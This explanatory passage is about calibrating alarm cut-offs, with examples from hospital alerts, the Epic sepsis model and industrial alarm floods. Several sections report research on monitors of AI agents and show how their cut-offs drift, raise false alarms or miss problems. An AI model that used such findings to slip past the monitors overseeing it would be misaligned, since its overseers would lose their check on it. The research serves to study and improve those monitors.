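A hospital needs a silent trial because past records are tidier than live data. During the trial, the system scores current patients and stores its alerts where staff can't see them. Suppose a past record lists a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, but the laboratory reported it two hours later. A test on that record may let the model use the result two hours before it would be available in practice. A silent trial exposes such errors, along with missing readings, repeated alerts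 for the same patient and clusters of alerts during busy shifts.

The trial should last long enough to include a useful number of patients in danger. The ward would see 100 in five days, but the trial should still run for several weeks to cover weekends and different staff. A unit with ten such patients a month would need ten months to reach 100. The hospital also has to decide in advance whether a doctor will look at the most extreme scores during the trial, since it may not be acceptable to leave a warning about a dying patient unread. A silent trial can't show whether nurses will respond to the alerts or whether their response will help.

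### Moving a cut-off to new data

Many organisations have no labelled cases of their own, so they set cut-offs on public data. Hakim and colleagues set a phishing detector's cut-offs to give a false alarm rate of 1% on old public emails, then tested it on a collection from 2025. On the newer emails, the rate was between 20.2% and 22.9%. At that rate, a hospital receiving 10,000 legitimate emails a day would have about 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. Even a cut-off above the score of every legitimate email in the old set gave a false alarm rate of 8.9% on the newer emails.

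The detectors still ranked phishing above legitimate email well, but their scores for legitimate email had shifted upwards, so the old cut-off was too low. Organisations that can label some of their own email can largely solve this by using it to set a new cut-off. For those that can't, Hakim and colleagues built a detector that scores an email only by simple rules and its similarity to known phishing. Its false alarm rate after the same move was 5.4%, much better but still over five times the budget.

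A small change in the work can have a similar effect. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested an alarm that checks AI agents' replies by their similarity to other text. The cut-off produced no alerts on 192 harmless replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate should have been below about 1.6%. After the researchers changed the wording of the requests and the format of the source documents, the alarm flagged 8% of Luna's harmless replies and 36% of Sol's. The cut-off was also so high that the alarm caught only one of 19 real problems in Luna's replies, compared with 11 at the original setting. Because both the wording and the format changed, the researchers can't tell from this test which mattered more.

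Chance alone rarely explains such large differences. In the Gao test with a 10% budget and a false-alarm rate of nearly 19%, the alarm sounded in 14 of 75 harmless cases. If the cases used to set the cut-off and those used to test it had been alike, 14 or more false alarms would occur less than twice in 1,000 attempts, allowing for chance variation in both sets.

Some cut-offs still work when they are moved to new data. With a false alarm budget of 5%, De Negri and colleagues' alarms had false alarm rates of 4.5% to 5.6% on new prompts from familiar sources and below 1% on prompts from unfamiliar ones. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets cut-offs for alarms that predict when an AI agent will fail its task. With a 10% budget, the actual false alarm rates were between about 7% and 13% on new runs of the same four benchmarks. An organisation can't tell beforehand whether a cut-off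 it moves will behave like these or like those of the phishing detectors, so it needs a local check each time.

A cut-off set for one model may not suit its replacement, because scores from two models are not on the same scale. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports a test that replaced one language model with a smaller one and aimed to keep the miss rate below 10%. A cut-off set on fresh cases gave a miss rate of 8.9%, while one set on the old model's scores gave 15.4%.

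### When the average hides one group

Suppose 1,000 patients don't need an alert. The false alarm rate is 2% for 900 of them and 32% for the other 100, who have chronic lung disease. The overall rate is 5%, which is within the limit set for the cut-off, but nurses on the lung ward receive false alerts for nearly one in three of these patients and may stop responding to alerts.

Gao found a possible example of this among AI agents. At the 5% budget, one alarm had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the workplace chat program Slack. Both percentages come from the same two false alarms, which were among 14 harmless Slack cases, so the true Slack rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The alarm's correct detections were also all in Slack tasks, which means it never went off on other types of task and gave no protection there.

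Testers should therefore report both error rates for each ward, site or type of task. If one group's false alarm rate is much too high, the hospital can give that group its own cut-off, but it needs at least 59 harmless cases from the group to certify a 5% limit. Equalising false alarm rates may make sensitivity unequal. If the lung patients need a much higher cut-off to stay within the false alarm limit, the system will miss more of those who are in danger. Whether to equalise false alarms or misses is a value judgement, and reducing both for that group may require a better score.

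### Catching a failure and warning in time

Most tests of alarms for language models count an alarm as a success whether it sounds early enough for someone to prevent the failure or too late.

De Negri and colleagues measured the difference by marking where each repetitive loop began. At a 5% budget, their alarms went off in at least 99% of the responses that fell into a loop. On two of the three language models they tested, the first alarm came before the loop began in about 58% to 72% of those responses. On the third, Mistral, the figure was 26% to 39%. Alarms placed at random would have come before the loop began in 17% to 34% of the cases they caught, depending on the model.

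One comparison was a rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches its maximum length. It had an area under the curve of 0.999, because every looping response reaches the maximum and hardly any normal one does, but it never gave early warning, because the loop had already filled the response by then. On prompts from unfamiliar sources, the simplest version of the alarm kept a low false alarm rate and still caught almost every loop, but its first alarm came early in only 20% of cases on one model and 12% on another.

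Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in an older method for detecting unusual computer activity. It caught every failed run on three of their four benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when it raised the alarm. Their own method left 15% to 39% of the run but caught only 56% to 93% of failures.

Earlier warnings usually involve a trade-off. On one benchmark, a version of Huang and colleagues' alarm that predicted failure within three steps caught nearly all failures, with 17% of the run left. A version that predicted failure at any later point in the run gave its warnings with 55% left but caught 88% of failures.

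The choice of threshold can also cause false alarms. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) monitored a simulated self-driving car and sounded an alarm when the estimated chance of staying safe fell below a threshold. In one collision, a threshold of 30% gave 0.34 seconds of warning, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than five metres. Raising the threshold to 50% gave 1.76 seconds, and 70% gave nearly 24 seconds. But the false alarm rate on safe drives rose from 0% at the lowest threshold to 75% at the middle one and 100% at the highest, which made the 70% warning useless. The researchers built each prediction model from only 30 recorded drives, so the exact rates could be well off.

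Testers can define a successful alert as one that comes early enough for staff to act. If a nurse takes 30 minutes to reach a patient and start treatment, an alert should count only if it comes at least 30 minutes before the patient deteriorates. The hospital can then compare cut-offs by how many useful alerts each gives within the budget.

Changing what happens when the threshold is crossed may also help more than changing the threshold. In another *ProbGuard* test, an AI agent doing household tasks ended in an unsafe state 41% of the time and completed 59% of its tasks. Stopping the agent at a strict threshold cut unsafe outcomes to 3%, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. When the agent was prompted to reconsider at the same threshold instead, 14% of outcomes were unsafe and it completed 48% of its tasks.

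### What to log and when to set a new cut-off

A system that logs only its alerts can't show what a lower cut-off would have caught. The log should hold every score, with the time, the patient's ward, any missing readings, and the versions of the model and cut-off in use. It should also record what staff did in response to each alert and when, and what later happened to every patient.

The number of alerts is the easiest thing to watch. The ward's cut-off produces 14 true alerts and 49 false ones on an average day, or 441 alerts a week. If patients' scores vary independently, the weekly total will reach 504 by chance about once in ten years. A hospital could use 504 as the trigger for a review, but it should first check in the silent trial how much the weekly total varies.

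A rise in alerts doesn't always mean the hospital needs a new cut-off. Suppose the daily number goes from 63 to 76. If a winter epidemic has doubled the number of patients in danger, there would be 28 true alerts and 48 false ones, so 37% would be correct. The cut-off is working as intended, and raising it would make staff miss patients when the danger is greatest. But if a new blood analyser reads slightly high and pushes the false alarm rate up to 6.3%, there would be 14 true alerts and 62 false ones, so only 18% would be correct. The hospital should then correct the readings or set a new cut-off. Staff can tell which has happened by checking what share of a random sample of alerts is correct.

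Some changes justify a new check even if the number of alerts stays the same:

- a new version of the model, or new training data
- a new ward, site or type of patient
- a different instrument, unit or coding system for one of the inputs
- a change in how often the system calculates scores
- a slower or faster response by staff, which changes how much warning they need

Software can watch for drift, a gradual change in the data, but the choice of what to measure matters. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* compared a monitor that responds to an increase in misses with one that responds to any change in the scores. In its simulations, when the scores shifted without causing extra misses, the first monitor raised an alarm 0.3% of the time and the second 97%. A drift monitor also makes repeated checks, so its own threshold has to suit how long it will run. Two standard methods tuned for 5,000 steps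 exceeded their false-alarm limit when they ran for 20,000.

### Cut-offs that adjust themselves

It may seem simpler to let software move the cut-off whenever the alarm rate drifts. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analysed a common rule for doing this. After each check, the new cut-off is

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

where *e* is 1 if the alarm sounded and 0 if it did not, α is the target alarm rate and η sets how quickly the cut-off moves. With a target of 5% and η of 0.1, each alarm raises the cut-off by 0.095 and each quiet check lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one check in 20 raises an alarm.

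The rule holds the alarm rate steady whether or not anything is wrong. If a fault permanently raises every score by 2 points, it causes about 2/0.1, or 20, extra alarms in total. The alarm rate then returns to 5% even though the fault is still present, because the cut-off has also risen by 2 points. A slow fault may go unnoticed. If it raises scores by 0.001 per check, the alarm rate settles at 6% and is still 6% after 10,000 checks, when scores have risen by 10 points.

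Atarmla also proves that, whatever the method, an alarm that must ignore harmless drift up to some speed can't be relied on to notice a fault that develops at up to twice that speed. If harmless drift lowers the scores at the top speed the alarm must ignore while a fault raises them twice as fast, the scores rise at that top speed, which looks exactly like harmless upward drift.

A self-adjusting cut-off is therefore safest with fixed limits, beyond which a person has to approve any change. The operator should also log the cut-off, because in the example the alarm rate looked almost normal while the cut-off rose by 10 points. A chart of the cut-off would have revealed the fault.

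### When alerts prevent the harm they predict

Once the alerts are on, the system looks worse when nurses act on them successfully. Suppose nurses prevent deterioration in half of the 14 patients whom the ward's system correctly identifies each day. The records will show that seven of these patients deteriorated, along with the six whom the system missed.

| | True performance | What the records show |
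|---|---|---|
| Patients in danger | 20 | 13 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 54% |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 11% |
| False alarm rate | 5.0% | 5.7% |

A manager who saw these records might conclude that the model had deteriorated and raise the cut-off, and patients whom an alert would have saved would no longer get one. Retraining on the same records could do more damage. Patients with high scores often did well because a nurse came, but the new model would learn only that they did well, and would give similar patients lower scores. The dip in deaths that Lengerich and colleagues found above a creatinine threshold may have a similar cause.

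The false alarm rate changes least, because seven extra patients make little difference to a group of 980, so it is the most dependable figure after the alerts go live. For sensitivity, the hospital can use the silent trial as its reference, because no alerts influenced those outcomes. It can also compare patients just above the cut-off with those just below. If the patients just above deteriorate less often despite their higher scores, the alerts are probably helping.

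The most reliable method is to withhold a small random share of alerts and compare outcomes with and without them. An ethics committee might accept this for borderline scores where nobody knows whether an alert helps, but would be unlikely to accept it for patients at obvious risk.

### Who may change the number

A data scientist can recalculate a cut-off to restore a 5% false alarm rate after an analyser changes, because the target rate stays the same. Whoever set the target should decide whether to change it, because raising it takes more of the nurses' time and lowering it means more missed cases. Both kinds of change need the same tests, and someone on the ward should approve them before a routine software update introduces them.

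In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer can describe which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Such a plan might cover recalibration on new data. A hospital that wants to move a cut-off itself should first check that the manufacturer's instructions allow it.

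Whoever changes the number next will need to know where it came from. A short record is enough, such as this one for the ward:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Alert above 62 |
| Unit | Points on model version 3's scale of 0 to 100; highest score per patient per day |
| Source | 95th lowest score of 99 harmless patients; 5% budget set by the medical director |
| Uncertainty | False alarm rate probably 2% to 9%; sensitivity 70%, from 14 of 20 patients (46% to 88%) |
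| Owner | Medical director |
| Review date | 1 April 2027, or sooner if weekly alerts reach 504 or the model or its inputs change |

The hospital should keep the record beside the setting in the software, so that nobody can edit the 62 without seeing it.

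## Too many alerts: the evidence from hospitals

A cut-off can stay within its false-alarm budget and still protect nobody if staff have stopped acting on the alerts. Hospitals have studied this problem for more than 20 years, mostly in software that warns doctors about risks such as allergies and drug interactions as they enter a prescription. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96% for the share of alerts that doctors override. At a large hospital in Alabama, doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026).

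### When an override is the right decision

An override rate measures how often doctors went ahead despite an alert, which may have been the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. If a doctor prescribes the drug and also orders the blood tests that the alert recommended, that may still count as an override.

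To judge whether an override was appropriate, researchers have pharmacists or doctors read the patient's chart and compare the decision with guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these judges approved of between 29% and 100% of overrides. The result depends on the type of alert and on where doctors receive it, as two of the studies show:

| Overrides judged appropriate | Outpatient clinics | Intensive care |
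|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 82% |
| Dose for poor kidney function | 12% | 88% |

The setting probably explains part of the gap. "Will monitor" is a believable reason in intensive care, where staff watch patients constantly, but less so for a patient about to go home. The two studies may also have used different criteria. Judges within a study usually agreed closely, which suggests they applied their criteria consistently, but another hospital might choose different criteria.

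Only five of the 23 studies examined whether patients were harmed, and all five found more harmful drug reactions after inappropriate overrides. A hospital therefore learns more from reviewing a sample of overrides than from the override rate. A lower rate isn't always better, since a doctor who follows a wrong alert may withhold a drug the patient needs.

Many of the Alabama alerts were probably wrong. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record. The others concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the drug before.

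But the prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same as the 98.9% for milder ones. If they had been weighing each alert, the two rates would probably have differed more. Physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect the alerts and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default. Most of the overrides may have been correct, but that doesn't show that the prescribers read the alerts.

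### What causes alert fatigue

There are two main explanations for alert fatigue. Doctors may be overloaded, receiving more information than they have time to sort and missing the useful alerts among the useless ones. In that case, a hospital should send fewer uninformative alerts. Or they may be desensitised, responding less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it, in which case the hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look.

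Ancker and colleagues tested both accounts using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to give a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders but almost no drug alerts, so the data could reveal little about what lowered acceptance of drug alerts.

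Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, which suggests that the number of alerts matters more than workload.

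An effect of this size would mean that adding a reminder can reduce the total number clinicians accept. Suppose they see three reminders per visit and accept 20%, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate drops to 14% and they accept 0.56. With a fifth, it drops to 9.8% and they accept 0.49. A hospital that adds a useful rule could therefore lose more accepted reminders from its existing rules than it gains from the new one.

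However, the study did not change the alerts clinicians received, so declining reminders may have led clinicians to see more reminders and more repeats. For example, if a patient refuses a flu vaccine, the reminder may come back at the next visit. The overload explanation also fits poorly with the finding that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked how often 46 clinicians accepted six new reminders. Acceptance did not peak early and then decline, as expected with desensitisation. Six reminders are too few to rule it out, however, and the researchers cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

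Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, offers another explanation. Ancker and colleagues summarise its finding that people learn from false alarms, consciously or not, that an alarm is unreliable, and respond to it less. False alarms may also make them worse at the task that the alarm interrupts. Learning to distrust an alarm differs from getting used to it, because a reliable alarm should keep its effect however often people hear it.

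Ignoring an unreliable alert can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor thinks a danger is worth acting on when its probability is at least 5%, and has learned that a certain alert is correct 2% of the time. By the cost-ratio formula, the doctor should dismiss the alert unless something else about the patient raises the probability to at least 5%. But a doctor who dismisses it without looking at the patient's details also misses the 2% of cases where the alert is correct. The log of overrides would look the same whether or not the doctor checked those details.

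### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the medical-records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

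The researchers used a cut-off of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended. From the totals in *External Validation*, the outcomes were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Its false alarm rate was 17%, and its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

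When a score separates sick patients from others poorly, a threshold can give too many alerts and still miss too many cases. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Picking 18% of hospital stays at random would have included about 460 sepsis cases, and the model's 6,971 alerts found about 380 more than that.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It recommended a higher one for doctors and nurses on the ward, and said that each health system has to balance misses against false alarms for each type of user. This is sound advice about false alarms, but it doesn't answer the finding about misses, because at any cut-off above 6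 the model would have missed at least the same 67% of cases.

The company also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These were the patients with sepsis who had an alert but did not receive antibiotics in time. They are the best measure of what the model could add, since the other 660 patients it correctly identified received timely treatment anyway. To reach the 183, staff would have had to examine 6,971 patients, or 38 for each one. At ten minutes per examination, that is more than six hours of work for each of the 183. A hospital could decide that this is worthwhile, but some of the 183 would probably have had the same outcome with earlier antibiotics, so the staff time per patient helped would be even higher.

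### Why the vendor's figures were better

Epic had reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the difference between Epic's figures and the Michigan researchers' came largely from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

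The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns nothing new from a score that rises afterwards. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis that limited the model to data from before patients with sepsis received treatment or medical tests. Its accuracy was then no better than chance. If the doctor's response is one of the inputs, moving the cut-off cannot make the warning come before the doctor suspects an infection.

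### More alerts from fewer patients

The model's alerts also increased sharply when the patients changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) covers the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. In the three weeks after a hospital's first case, total sepsis alerts per day rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled when staff were already under strain.

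The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the alerts had become less accurate. Patients in hospital at that time were sicker on average, and a model designed to detect severe infection might be expected to react to a severe new virus. Covid-19 may also have produced readings that the model flagged as sepsis but that called for different treatment. A hospital can't tell which explanation is right from the number of alerts alone, so it would have to check a sample of them. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts and need a way to handle such surges. A hospital could decide beforehand which alerts staff should answer first when there are too many.

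Performance also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Many patients at these hospitals have abnormal readings for other reasons, which probably makes sepsis harder to pick out.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the original version of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. At the same cut-off of 6, the model raised an alert in only 4.9% of visits, compared with 18% of stays in Michigan. But it caught only about 15% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, so patients were probably little better protected than in Michigan.

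### Later versions and other sepsis alerts

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, the original's positive predictive value was 7% to 14%, about half that of the new version. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

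The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the new version can't give reliable scores that early to patients without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If none of them would have had a useful alert, the model caught 42% to 54% of all cases.

The burden also depends on what staff use the alerts for. They would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin in the next 12 hours, but only four to eight to catch one that would begin at any point in the hospital stay. An alert might therefore justify adding a patient to a watch list but not giving antibiotics straight away.

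The researchers note that their results could be too favourable. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may have prompted those orders. However, the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests this effect was small.

Reported accuracy has generally been higher for several rival systems, including COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, than for Epic's new version. Those figures come from other hospitals and patient groups, so they don't show which system would do best on the same ward.

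*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* made a more direct comparison, running a model with five inputs alongside two other ways of finding severe sepsis in an emergency department over 15 months:

| | Sensitivity | False alerts a day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, alerting at 5% risk | 76% | 9.6 | 5.8% |
| Triage nurse | 54% | 6.4 | 6.1% |
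| Simple rule based on standard criteria | 22% | 0.8 | 17.2% |

Only the simple rule looks good on positive predictive value, but it missed nearly four in five cases. The model was far better than the original Epic model at distinguishing sick patients from others, but its positive predictive value was lower than the Epic model's 12% because severe sepsis was much rarer among these patients.

The study also reports that a 4% threshold would have raised sensitivity to 79%, with 11.2 false alerts a day. By these figures, each additional case caught would have brought roughly 70 more false alerts, compared with about 16 for each case caught at the 5% threshold.

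### Alarms on bedside monitors

A bedside monitor checks readings such as pulse and oxygen saturation continuously, so even a brief disturbance can set off an alarm. For example, the oxygen reading may drop for a few seconds when a patient moves or a sensor slips. A hospital can reduce these alarms by changing the alarm limit or by requiring the reading to stay beyond it for some time before the alarm sounds.

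Delaying an alarm and lowering its limit have different risks. Suppose monitors in a hypothetical ward sound 100 alarms a day for oxygen saturation below 90%, and 70 of these readings recover within 15 seconds. A 15-second delay would cut the alarms to 30 a day. Suppose lowering the limit to 88% instead would cut them to 55.

If a patient's saturation falls by one percentage point a minute, the delay makes the alarm sound 15 seconds later, while the lower limit makes it sound two minutes later. The delay postpones the alarm less than the lower limit does unless saturation falls faster than eight points a minute. If saturation settles at 89%, the delayed alarm still sounds, but an alarm set at 88% never does.

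If the delay timer restarts whenever the reading returns to 90%, a patient who wavers between 89% and 90% could go an hour without an alarm. Averaging the readings over the past minute could avoid this. Patients with chronic lung disease whose saturation is always low need a personal limit, because a short delay would not stop their alarms.

A fall from 100 alarms to 30 doesn't show whether patients are safe. To find out, the hospital has to look for patients who deteriorated without an alarm or with a late one, and such events are rare. If it finds none in a three-month trial, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be about one a month, which many wards would consider unacceptable. Before switching on the new setting, the hospital can replay stored readings through it and have a clinician examine the alarms that would have disappeared to see which were real warnings.

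### Removing rules and ranking alerts

The simplest remedy is to remove rules that rarely help. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after a hospital discontinued irrelevant alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) mentions another in which dropping alerts about inactive ingredients reduced the number of allergy alerts. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with types of alert that doctors usually override for good reasons, including allergy alerts. But even if 95% of a rule's overrides are appropriate, the other 5% may include a patient with a fatal allergy, so narrowing the rule to the drugs most likely to cause a reaction is safer than deleting it.

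Ranking alerts by danger keeps the same rules for triggering them but changes how forcefully the software presents each one. A serious alert might block the prescription until the doctor responds, while a minor one appears as a line of text. Poly and colleagues think that alerts that block prescriptions could reduce inappropriate overrides, but warn that hospitals have to use them carefully. Such alerts can delay urgent treatment when they are false, so they need a much higher positive predictive value than alerts shown as a line of text.

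There is some indirect evidence that less intrusive alerts work. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied an emergency department in Seoul where alerts appeared within the order form without interrupting the doctor. Doctors overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts, a lower rate than in most studies. They overrode fewer alerts when the patient was sicker, with rates of 57% for the most severe cases and 69% for the least severe. In Alabama, where each alert halted the order, the severity of the recorded reaction made almost no difference to the override rate.

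The Seoul study had no comparison group with interruptive alerts, so the lower rate could reflect differences in doctors, patients or rules. The software also checked each part of an order as the doctor entered it. A doctor who corrected a mistyped dose may therefore have counted as following the alert, even if they would have corrected it anyway.

### Local limits and suppressed alerts

The evidence for setting limits locally is clearest for sepsis, where the four health systems needed cut-offs from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases. Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation of the new version. If all four had used 25, the site that needed 14 would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three would have caught more cases and had more false alerts than with their own cut-offs. Every site had fine-tuned the model, so the study can't show how much fine-tuning helped.

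Many hospitals also mute repeated alerts for a fixed time. When Wong and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the rest were still false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the same rule on data from three Boston-area hospitals. Muting reduced the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. The researchers think that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced later, correct ones.

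How much this matters depends on what happens after the first alert. The second alert may be unnecessary if a nurse watches the patient closely for the next eight hours, but if the nurse examines the patient, finds nothing and moves on, muting removes the warning when it is most useful. A hospital could still send an alert during the muted period if the score rises well above the one that caused the first alert.

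Software can also use a patient's history to suppress alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that the Alabama hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had already received the drug, but they did not test this. The 52% covers alerts for patients who received the drug after staff had recorded the allergy, which is some evidence that they can tolerate it. Suppressing the full 70% is riskier because it includes alerts for patients who received the drug only before staff recorded the allergy, and for some of them that dose may have caused the allergic reaction.

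Even the larger cut would barely change how prescribers respond. It would reduce the hospital's alerts from 101,000 a year to about 30,000, but prescribers had overridden 98.8% of the remaining alerts too. They might pay more attention to fewer alerts, but only a trial could show this. The 70% of alerts that the software would suppress also included 718 of the 1,074 that prescribers had accepted. The hospital would want to know why prescribers accepted those 718, since some of them may have prevented harm.

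Training the software to predict overrides would be more dangerous. The Alabama prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions, so the software would learn to hide nearly all of those alerts. It should instead be trained on what happened to patients who took the drug.

### Fewer alerts and better outcomes

Most of this research counts alerts, overrides or correct predictions. Légat and colleagues found only one study that reported what happened to patients with drug allergy alerts, and in that study overridden alerts did not often lead to harm. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure deaths or other outcomes.

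The evidence is better on whether sepsis alerts help at all. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). If 15 in 100 patients would have died without the alerts, about 12 would die with them. Admissions to intensive care did not change detectably. Hospitals often introduce an alert along with training or faster treatment, so the alert may not account for the whole reduction in deaths. The comparison was also between having an alert system and having none, so it can't show whether a hospital with too many alerts would save lives by reducing them.

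A trial of that question would need about 4,400 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 14% to 12%. The Michigan hospital had 2,552 cases in ten and a half months, so it would need about three years to enroll both groups. A single hospital can instead measure something that happens more often, such as how long patients with sepsis wait for antibiotics or how many overrides a pharmacist judges to be unsafe, and compare wards that have the new alerts with wards that still have the old ones.

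## Alarm floods and suppressed warnings outside medicine

Investigators of an industrial accident can often reconstruct second by second what the operators and software did. Their reports show in more detail than hospital statistics how a threshold fails, although each report covers only one event.

### The refinery explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the storm disturbed several other parts of the plant. Operators shut down most of the affected units but kept the catalytic cracker running. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that a vessel's outlet valve had closed although the control system showed it as open, so pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid. When the vessel was full, the liquid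 escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, some five hours after the trouble began.

To understand the problem, the operators had to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. Their screens had no process overview to make this obvious, and any alarm that pointed to it was mixed in with hundreds of others. According to the executive's full 1997 investigation report, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

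The number of alarms was measured, but their effect on the operators is inferred. The inference is reasonable, since nobody can read, understand and act on an alarm in a few seconds. HSE lists the excess of alarms among several failures, including poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Better thresholds might not have prevented the explosion, because even with only ten alarms the operators would still have been looking at a display that showed the closed valve as open.

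### What the standards ask for

Two documents set out how process plants should manage alarms: EEMUA 191, a guide from the British-based Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation in the United States. In both, an alarm is a signal that requires the operator to act, and an event that requires no action belongs in a log or on a status display. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) summary of the Milford Haven incident similarly recommends documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting the total to what one operator can monitor.

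A team goes through the plant's alarms one at a time and writes down each alarm's possible cause, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. For the fuel tank whose alarm sounds at 14.65 metres, the action is to close the inlet valve and the time available is 15 minutes. If the team can't name an action, it removes the alarm. If two alarms call for the same action at the same time, it usually keeps only one.

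The two documents also give target rates for each operator:

| Measure | Usual target |
|---|---|
| Average over a long period | About one alarm every 10 minutes; two may be manageable |
| After a major upset | No more than about 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Share of alarms at each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

At Milford Haven, the two operators together received about 250 alarms per 10 minutes. If the alarms were split evenly, each operator received more than 12 times the target rate for an upset.

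A target of one alarm every 10 minutes allows 144 a day. If an operator is responsible for 1,000 different alarms, each can sound only about once a week on average. A team that adds alarms one by one, each with a sensible limit, can still create an unmanageable system. This is why the standards require regular review as well as careful design. The plant counts its alarms, corrects the few that sound most often, and controls who may change a limit or silence an alarm and for how long.

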